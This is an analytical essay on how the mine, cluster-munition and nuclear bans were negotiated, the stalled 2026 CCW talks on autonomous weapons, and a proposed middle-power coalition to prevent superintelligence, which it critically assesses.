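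CCW members agreed in 2003 on a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. In 2006 Israel used them heavily in Lebanon, and a few months later the CCW held a review conference. Some members had proposed negotiating a protocol on cluster munitions, but several others objected, which was enough to block negotiations under the consensus rule. On the conference's last day, Norway announced that it would start its own negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) gives this account and presents the resulting negotiations, the Oslo Process, as a model.

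Norway ran the process in a core group with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. Four of the seven, including Norway, had been in the core group on mines, and many campaigners had campaigned against both mines and cluster munitions. The Oslo Process therefore shows that people who had made one treaty this way could make another, but it is weaker evidence that a new set of governments could.

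In February 2007, 46 governments met in Oslo and set a goal of concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. More than 100 came to later meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. As in 1997, only governments that endorsed a declaration, this time the one from Wellington, could take full part in the final negotiations. The rules again let two-thirds of them decide a disputed point, but they never had to vote. 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation in Dublin on 30 May 2008, 18 months after Norway's announcement.

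The core group wrote the drafts and revised them after each meeting, instead of following the usual UN practice of printing every government's preferred wording in brackets until somebody concedes. Norway also paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend. In *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations based on more than 90 interviews, Borrie (2009) writes that Norway and other governments funded independent research on the weapons, and that this helped change how diplomats discussed them. Norway also funded the book, so its praise of Norwegian funding should be treated with some caution, but the claim is plausible given how much the ICRC's study had helped the mine ban.

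### Two concessions in Dublin

The Oslo conference of 1997 had refused nearly every exception. The governments in Dublin accepted two important ones.

Norway's partners had set out to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, which left room to argue about which ones do. The treaty's definition excludes a weapon that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to find and attack a single target, have an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and be able to deactivate itself electronically if that mechanism fails.

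These tests are fairly strict. Borrie describes a French artillery shell, the F.1, that held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each. The submunitions could self-destruct, but there were far too many of them, and each was too light, for the shell to qualify. France took the shell out of service in connection with signing the treaty and said it would destroy its stock.

The American delegation had asked for a similar exemption for self-destructing mines in 1997 and failed to get it. The complaint made then also applies here, since only rich armies can afford submunitions that recognise a tank. But a shell that releases two or three large submunitions leaves far fewer duds than one that releases dozens, so the Dublin exemption was easier to defend on humanitarian grounds. The exemption probably also made the treaty easier for European arms producers to accept.

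The concession on joint operations was harder to justify. Article 1 of the convention forbids members "under any circumstances" to use cluster munitions or to assist anyone else in using them. An officer from a member state who helped plan a joint operation might have broken that rule if American aircraft then dropped cluster bombs, so allies of the United States, including Canada, insisted on protection.

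Article 21 therefore allows members to carry out military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. It must also tell its partners about its obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

The negotiators never agreed on what this meant. Human Rights Watch (2010) argued that a member's forces may join an operation but may not help with the banned act, because the treaty's stated purpose is to end the suffering "for all time". Others argued that the ban on assistance does not apply during joint operations. Human Rights Watch's reading fits the treaty's purpose better, but the other side has a real argument, because the list of things that Article 21 still forbids is short and does not mention assistance. In the title of *Article 21 of the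 Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Sarens asks whether the clause undermines the ban.

The clause weakens the ban, but governments that expected to fight beside the Americans would have found it hard to join without one like it. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty had the same problem with American mines on their territory and had left it unsettled.

Supporters of the ban made no such concessions in the CCW, where talks on a weaker protocol continued for three years after Dublin. One draft (United Nations, 2011) would have let a state delay giving up its banned types for eight years, and then for up to four more, and use them in the meantime with a senior commander's approval. The consensus rule that had stopped the ban's supporters in 2006 now let them block this draft, which they thought would make the weapon respectable again. Their refusal was consistent, but the draft might have put some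 limits on the United States, Russia and China, and no treaty on cluster munitions has bound those three since.

### The record on cluster munitions

The convention took effect in August 2010 and has 112 members. Mines Action Canada (2026), presenting that year's Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained 179 million submunitions, about two-thirds as many as fell on Laos. No member is confirmed to have used, produced or exported the weapons since joining. The one open case is in Mali, where someone appears to have used them, but investigators have not yet established who.

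The record is much worse outside the treaty, where Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions in the period the 2026 Monitor covers. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, which Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) describes as the second-highest total since the Monitor began counting. Ukraine had 927 of these casualties, nearly all from attacks rather than unexploded remnants.

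Eighteen states still make the weapons or reserve the right to, including five NATO members: Greece, Poland, Romania, Turkey and the United States. The Monitor found new production in nine of the 18. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but the country has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US defence department. A government outside a ban can evidently stop making a weapon when it has little use for it and start again when it finds a buyer.

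Lithuania became the first member to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on 6 March 2025. It cited national security, as it did when it left the Mine Ban Treaty nine months later. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, called the decision regrettable (*Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Counter-IED Report). The other four countries that have left the Mine Ban Treaty, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland, had never joined the cluster munitions ban, so it had fewer members near Russia to lose. Vanuatu joined in September 2025 and brought the total back to 112, though it has much less military weight than Lithuania.

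The members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. They agreed on a plan for 2027–32 that gives more attention to environmental damage than the previous one, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). They also condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to a Cambodian official cited in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). Thailand, which is not a member, had used the weapons against Cambodia the year before, and the conference could do little more than condemn such use.

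### Taking the method to nuclear weapons

Most states have belonged for decades to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promise not to acquire them, and all members promise to pursue disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. By 2010 many governments without nuclear weapons had concluded that the five were modernising their arsenals instead of giving them up.

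UNODA traces the nuclear ban to that year's review conference, where members expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear explosion. Norway held a conference on the subject in 2013, and Mexico and Austria each held another in 2014. As with mines, the organisers brought in survivors and experts on the weapon's effects, and gave much less time to deterrence theory. 127 governments endorsed an Austrian pledge to work towards prohibiting nuclear weapons.

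The next review conference, in 2015, ended without consensus. Supporters of a ban then went to the UN General Assembly, where 138 states voted to set up a working group. The group recommended negotiating a treaty, and in October 2016 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 123 to 38 to hold a conference to do so.

The Assembly invited every UN member, whereas in 1997 states had to endorse a declaration to get a seat. But the nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies refused to come, so the conference had much the same self-selected membership as the other two. An Austrian ambassador quoted by Human Rights Watch gave the negotiators' "high unity of purpose" as a main reason for their speed. Even if all 38 opponents had attended, the 123 supporters would have had about three-quarters of the votes.

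Using the Assembly gave the treaty the UN's authority, and the conference could decide by a two-thirds majority. Working through the Assembly also meant stricter rules for outsiders. Campaigners and the ICRC could speak in open sessions but could not attend the closed meetings on the final text.

Delegates negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in only four weeks, one in March 2017 and three in June and July. They adopted it on 7 July by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, which had been in the core group on mines 20 years earlier, cast the vote against. Of the three conferences, only this one voted on its treaty. Under a consensus rule, that one objection would have blocked the text.

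### Why the allies stayed away

The treaty bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. If a country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons, as several NATO members do for the United States, joins the treaty, it must have them removed promptly, by a deadline that the treaty's members set (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The treaty has no equivalent of the cluster convention's Article 21.

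Germany attended the members' first meeting, in June 2022, as an observer. Its delegate said that with Russia "openly aggressive", joining would "collide with our membership in NATO including nuclear deterrence". Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Norway, another observer, also supported NATO's position. Norway had launched the ban on cluster munitions and hosted the first of the humanitarian conferences. None of the NATO members that helped steer the Ottawa Process, including Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands, has joined the nuclear ban.

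These governments had been willing to annoy the United States over mines and cluster munitions. They could give up either weapon and still rely on American protection, but the nuclear ban would have required them to give up that protection. Middle powers that are willing to oppose the United States on one subject may therefore be unwilling to do so on another, so support for earlier bans is a poor guide to which states would support the next.

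The treaty took effect in January 2021. allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) reports 75 members and another 26 signatories. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed. They have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the president of the General Assembly told the treaty's first review conference that the total will probably grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

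That review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration calling nuclear deterrence a "fallacy", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear explosions and tests, which they can do without the nuclear powers. But they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The states that carried out the tests are all outside the treaty and have no obligations under it.

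### The three bans compared

| | Mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| From launch to adopted text | Under 12 months | 18 months | About 8 months from the committee vote, after more than three years of preparation |
| From adoption to entry into force | 17 months | 26 months | 42 months |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 |
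| Nuclear-armed members | Britain, France | Britain, France | None |
| Weapons destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions | None |

Opposition from the great powers did not slow the drafting. The formal negotiations on nuclear weapons, the subject the opponents cared about most, took four weeks. That was longer than the final conferences in Oslo and Dublin but still quick, largely because the opponents did not attend. Ratification took longer with each treaty. The cluster convention needed ten fewer ratifications than the Mine Ban Treaty but took nine months longer to get them.

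Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the bans on mines and cluster munitions, credits the treaties to four features of the negotiations: a common purpose, voting, deadlines, and openness to campaigners and affected countries. These are sensible suggestions, but all three cases ended in a treaty, so comparing them cannot show which features were necessary. The nuclear talks were the least open to campaigners and still produced a treaty. All four features also concern how to agree on a treaty's text. The three conferences shared most of them, yet the treaties had very different effects on the weapons.

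The difference came mainly from who owned the weapons. Dozens of countries had mines, and many had cluster munitions, so each ratification could eliminate some weapons even though the biggest powers stayed out. France gave up its F.1 shell but still had plenty of other artillery. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which they regard as the ultimate guarantee of their security and have nothing to replace them with. The members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to destroy. South Africa, which presided over the review conference, had dismantled its own long before the treaty existed.

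Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, since nearly all the leading developers are in two countries. But no government has yet built its defence around superintelligence, because nobody has it. If a ban came early enough, states would be giving up something they hoped to have rather than an arsenal they already had. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers suggests that this can be easier, at least when no great power badly wants the weapon.

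### Whether stigma only needs more time

At their first meeting, members of the nuclear ban treaty said their aim was "further stigmatizing and de-legitimizing nuclear weapons", according to *TPNW First Meeting of States Parties* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the nuclear counterpart of the ICBL. Supporters do not claim that the treaty has disarmed any country. In their view, a ban changes what people find acceptable, and that takes decades. The treaty has been in force for less than six years, and China and France took far longer than that to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

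That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let China and France keep their nuclear weapons. American restraint in using mines is better support, though much of it may be because the United States didn't need them.

The cluster convention offers a fairer test, because supporters made a prediction about it. *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*, written by the campaign group Article 36 five years after the convention took effect, argued that the treaty had made use "much less likely" and that international condemnation would eventually end it. Eleven years later, members have kept their promise, but the worst users have not changed their behaviour. In 2024 Russia was the only state to vote against the General Assembly's resolution supporting the convention (Cluster Munition Monitor 2025), and this isolation did not stop it from using the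 weapons in Ukraine. Condemnation may still end use eventually, but the recent trend is in the wrong direction.

There is not yet a trend in the right direction for nuclear weapons either. In its declaration, the review conference expressed alarm that governments are relying more on deterrence. Supporters can answer that things might have been worse without the treaty, which nobody can disprove, or that pressure will build inside democracies first. One would expect to see that pressure in Japan. The Nobel Committee gave the 2024 Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Many people in Japan wanted their government to attend the treaty's meeting the following March, if only as an observer, but it did not. If stigma did work this way, it would also put the most pressure on countries with free media and active campaigners, and much less on Russia, China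 or North Korea, which is one reason an ally of the United States might resist it.

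## Autonomous weapons: a majority for a treaty in a forum that blocks it

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are now roughly where supporters of a mine ban were in May 1996. They had a large majority at a CCW review conference, but it required consensus, as it had in 1996, so they had to settle for a text their opponents could accept. No other attempt to write international rules on AI resembles the landmine talks so closely. But in 1996 Canada offered to host the next meeting before the delegates had left Geneva, and no government appears to have made such an offer this time.

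CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years and then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the 2021 review conference, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed a binding protocol, so members told the group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). The following March, Russia held up the group for two of its five days by refusing to adopt the agenda. In 2023 members gave the group the more useful task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument". They added "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so nobody had to say whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session.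 By September 2025, 42 countries thought it was good enough to start negotiating from. Members could have taken this up at their annual meeting that November, but the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### From the expert report to the October vote

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so the review conference in November had to decide what came next. In August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to start negotiating. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*, a Norwegian news item about the appeal, says that armies have used partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran. But nobody had confirmed that any weapon had picked out and attacked people with no human involved. Ukraine's armed forces believe that some Russian drones now guide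 themselves as they near a target, and Ukrainian experts examined the wreck of one that killed three people at a petrol station in July. This is far less evidence of harm than campaigners against mines had.

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted on the final day that the group would agree on anything, because the United States and Russia opposed the text. But the group adopted its report by consensus, with a set of elements for an instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

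To get that agreement, the treaty's supporters had to let American and Russian representatives delete or dilute provisions that most governments wanted. One person who knew the talks called it "death by a thousand paper cuts". But the supporters now had a written basis for negotiations that the great powers had not blocked, which Axworthy had lacked when he issued his challenge. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaigners, had already counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the elements, 66 of them CCW members.

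In mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed doing so. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico had been in the core group on mines, and New Zealand had helped steer the cluster munitions talks. Canada and Norway, which had launched those two processes, did not join the proposal. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The seven governments did not say which weapons the protocol should prohibit.

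Løvold's newsletter is the most detailed account of that autumn, but its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants binding rules.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the review conference's committee on the subject, circulated a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) names the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

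The vote overstated support for a treaty, much as the Assembly's vote on mines had in 1996. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could mean voluntary guidelines. It also left the matter with the CCW, where Russia and the United States could block progress.

The number of states that support a treaty depends on what counts as support. Løvold cites a list of 130 countries that have signalled support at some time. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the November conference, but according to the legal news site Jurist, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, puts the number that wanted binding rules at around 100.

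The total is close to the 97 signatures on the Brussels Declaration on mines, but the Brussels signatories had made a much firmer commitment. A fairer comparison is with October 1996, when Canada went ahead with only about 50 governments behind a ban. If all 98 states were CCW members, they made up about three-quarters of the membership, which would be enough to win a two-thirds vote, but the CCW does not hold votes.

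### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 12 and 13 November, before the conference opened, Russia stopped two annual CCW meetings from adopting their agendas. It wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and any member to be able to cut them off. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to the Russian conditions too.

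Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegates instead met informally, in private and without observers. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said afterwards that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia had used the same tactic in March 2022, so the other members had reason to expect it, but under the consensus rule they could not overrule Russia.

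The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A clear majority nevertheless supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen governments wanted to finish in one year instead of two. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed after that.

| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Mid-October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft due in 2027 |
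| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft due by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
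| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia was responsible for the last changes. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. Russia's position is that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The United States did not want binding rules either, but it is not linked in the accounts to the final deletions.

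Two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc. Of these five, only Israel had voted against the October resolution. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The wording on Friday night looks a lot like the French position. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, so a government that gave up mines may still want to avoid binding limits on AI weapons.

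Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, four of the seven sponsors, softened their demands in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat said. But the consensus rule gave them a veto too. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban had used theirs in the CCW in 2011 to block a weaker protocol. In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject any mandate for less than a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". A refusal would have left the CCW with no process on autonomous weapons and given any government that wanted to start one elsewhere an opportunity to do so.

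Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will work on the instrument through 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether it should be binding. The 2028 date comes from Schialer's draft, which called for a draft protocol by then. The deal weakened that to a report, and a single member can still block whatever the report recommends.

The new mandate is also close to the one from 2021. Members told the experts then to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and have now told them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This is some progress, since an instrument is a document that governments could adopt, but it took five years.

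### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that the CCW could not produce a treaty on autonomous weapons and that supporters of a treaty should negotiate one elsewhere. It named four faults in the forum. Members did not share a purpose, since some wanted to restrict the weapons and others spent the meetings praising them. Russia, for example, said that machines cannot "panic" like humans. The consensus rule let a few states block the rest, the talks had no deadlines, and Russia and India had tried to stop campaigners from speaking about the draft report. Human Rights Watch predicted that the CCW could deliver at most a weak voluntary commitment.

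The prediction has held up well. Four years later, members have not agreed on even a voluntary commitment, and three of the four faults contributed heavily to the outcome in November. The fourth, the lack of a deadline, is less of a problem now that the experts have a date for their report.

More people have since taken up the argument. On 14 November Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against mines and cluster munitions. She said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal limits in the CCW. After the conference Løvold wrote that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate and again called for a binding instrument.

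Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW. Pakistan told the conference that its decision would determine the convention's credibility. By those standards the CCW has failed, but neither government has announced a plan to work in another forum.

### The case for staying

Defenders of the result say it is the most the consensus rule allowed. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Thöni expects the experts to determine which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which governments could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", according to the Associated Press, though she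 granted that others might view it less favorably. A diplomat who took part told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". The United States also compromised, since it had asked for five years and got two.

There is also a military argument for staying in the CCW. A protocol that the United States, Russia and China joined would restrain far more of the armies likely to use these weapons than a treaty without those three. Mines were easier to give up alone because many officers doubted that they were much use, but few would say that about drones today. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, credits drones with most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. People still control most drones, but a country that expects to fight Russia will hesitate to give up the autonomous kind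 while Russia keeps it. Five of Russia's and Belarus's neighbours have just left the Mine Ban Treaty for much the same reason.

This is a good argument for wanting Russia and the United States in a treaty, but it does not show that waiting in the CCW will bring them in. Both have resisted binding rules since at least 2021, and nothing in the new mandate gives them a reason to change position.

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW and still stay in the CCW, as supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions did. They could use the September elements as a first draft. If they did not want to organise the talks themselves, they could ask the General Assembly to vote to convene them, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. An outside process would take money and diplomats' time, and it would give Russia an excuse to abandon the expert group.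 Russia's departure seems a small loss, since it would not accept the word "negotiate". The case for at least preparing an outside process is stronger than the case for waiting until 2028.

### Why no government has issued a challenge

Until November, even the treaty's strongest supporters addressed their demands to the CCW. The 42 countries that endorsed the draft elements in 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments in September 2026, ministers and UN officials also called for negotiations to begin at the CCW's review conference, as Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

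One likely reason is that the CCW has never quite failed on autonomous weapons. Its members have renewed or improved the experts' mandate each time, so supporters could hope that the next session would go better. On mines, by contrast, members finished their protocol in May 1996, which left governments that wanted more with nothing to wait for, and in 2006 they refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions. Guterres had also set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which gave supporters a reason to wait for this year's conference.

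The scope of a treaty on autonomous weapons is also harder to define. Governments could join the Oslo negotiations in 1997 by endorsing a total ban on one kind of weapon. Most supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want to prohibit some of them and regulate the rest, and some missile defences already work without human control. A host would have to write an entry declaration strict enough to exclude governments that wanted to wreck the talks, but loose enough to admit those that wanted to keep such defences.

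The war in Ukraine probably matters more than either. Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway defied the United States over mines when Russia seemed weak. Their governments now depend more on American protection and are helping Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones. None of them has given this reason, so it is a guess.

By early December no government had publicly announced an outside process. Two weeks without an announcement is weak evidence that none will come, since Axworthy waited five months after the 1996 CCW conference before issuing his challenge. But Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 had both taken their first steps before the delegates left. Rauf told Inter Press Service on 24 November that supporters are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it stays blocked. He thought their decision would depend on what the next two years of talks produce and on their own political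 will. A government that wants to start an outside process now has to explain why it is not waiting until 2028.

### Rules for weapons, not for frontier models

Even the treaty that its supporters wanted would do little about frontier AI. Human Rights Watch's version would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. Those rules cover what armies may build and use, so they would not stop a company from training a more capable model or make it test one before release. A drone can also find its target with software far simpler than a frontier model. The CCW restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, so a general-purpose model in a data centre is outside its scope.

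A frontier AI treaty would also face different opponents. Russia did most of the blocking in Geneva, but it is not a leading developer of frontier models. China, which is, was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution, but its position on weapons talks is weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on its AI companies. Only the United States would be a central obstacle to both treaties.

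The behaviour of the treaty's supporters is more relevant to frontier AI. Nearly 100 governments were willing to consider binding rules, they had a text to start from, and three earlier treaties had shown how to proceed without the great powers. But they accepted two more years of talks instead. To make a frontier AI treaty the way those three were made, many of these governments would have to go ahead without the United States on a technology they mostly buy from American companies.

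## A proposed middle-power agreement to prevent superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers start an AI treaty without the United States and China, then bring both in with trade restrictions, sanctions and, if those fail, force. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the plan to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, and thinks it is unworkable.

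The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants much the same limits on AI but would start with the two superpowers. Neither plan comes from a government.

### Why middle powers might lose whoever wins

The case for a middle-power coalition rests on a companion paper, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*. It assumes that AI will take over most AI research. From then on, the country with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it could overpower every other country. The race would end in one of three ways, all bad for a middle power: one superpower wins, humans lose control of the AI, or the country that is behind attacks the leader before the leader can overpower it.

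A middle power could still ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the middle power could not resist if the superpower stopped respecting its sovereignty.

Other researchers recommend something close to this wager. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say middle powers should compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. The research group Forethought wants them to secure access to American AI while building factories, robots and chips, which powerful AI will need.

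Forethought's advice points to a weakness in the premise. If an AI leader still needs other countries' factories and materials, those countries keep some bargaining power, at least until the leader can replace what they supply. The companion paper also accepts that outcomes become much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. The claim that middle powers lose in every case therefore depends on a particular forecast. A government could still reasonably want insurance in case that forecast comes true, without being sure that it will.

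### How the coalition would form and press outsiders

The plan has two parts. The first is a set of limits on AI development, with inspections. The paper suggests borrowing this part from articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty. The second is a way to make countries accept the limits when the most important countries do not want to.

Governments could sign the agreement without immediately having to restrict trade or confront a superpower, because it would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, each government could see how many others were willing to join. The Mine Ban Treaty also needed a minimum membership to take effect, but any 40 states were enough.

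By rough 2025 figures, the European Union and India together would just pass both tests. Rich countries could not pass both alone, because the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the population. They would need India or several other large developing countries.

Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* says that a group including the EU, India, Japan, Brazil and Canada could rival the influence of the two superpowers. Their combined influence may be that great, but the plan depends on their using it for a single purpose.

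Once the agreement took effect, members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. These restrictions are meant to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows, since each new member enlarges the market that outsiders cannot easily reach.

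Members would impose escalating penalties on countries outside the agreement that continued dangerous research. They would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut all economic ties. The agreement would specify in advance which activity triggers which penalty, and members would act together so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation.

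The last step is force, which members could claim as self-defence because they would recognise the most dangerous kinds of AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This claim is legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about how far that covers attacks that have not happened yet. Members could promise not to object to each other's strikes, but a treaty among themselves could not remove a non-member's protection under the Charter.

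If the coalition grew large enough, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining it, and the one left outside would be isolated from almost everyone. The hope is that the superpowers would then race to join the coalition instead of racing to build superintelligence. The plan does not assume that the coalition could overpower both at once.

The superpower that was behind in AI, currently China, would have the stronger reason to join first, because a freeze would stop its rival from getting further ahead. But many of the other members would be American allies. If China joined, they would be taking part with it in sanctions against the United States, and some of them would probably leave.

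### Where the pressure could fail

The economic penalties have to work before a superpower thinks it is close to building superintelligence. A commenter on the online summary argued that if leaders in Washington or Beijing believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous losses for a chance to get it first. One of the plan's authors called the argument reasonable and said it was why the plan includes force. In the worst cases, the author added, sanctions might at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, which would have "a good chance of being effective".

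That reply makes the plan depend on its least believable step. The United States, China and Russia have most of the world's nuclear weapons, and very few of the likely members have any. The same group had earlier concluded that nuclear-armed middle powers' deterrence of a superpower's AI programme would be "exceedingly shaky" if they acted by themselves, because their threats would be vague and could not be carried out in small steps. A coalition would have much more economic power than any of its members, but its threat to bomb an American data centre would be no more believable.

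Withholding supplies is a better option, but it may not work for long. The same authors wrote that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it, but that the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the three that dominate the market for the fast memory used in AI chips. But the agreement's conditions for taking effect are based on output and population, so a coalition could meet both without these three countries and have little to withhold.

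Members would also bear the first economic costs. Restricting AI services from non-members would cut off at least some of the American models that members' companies and public services use. Sanctions against the United States would cost members far more.

The same commenter pointed out that the United States can target members individually rather than confront the whole coalition. It can offer one member a better trade deal or threaten to withdraw US protection, making it more attractive to leave early than to stay. The author called this a good point, said there had not been time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

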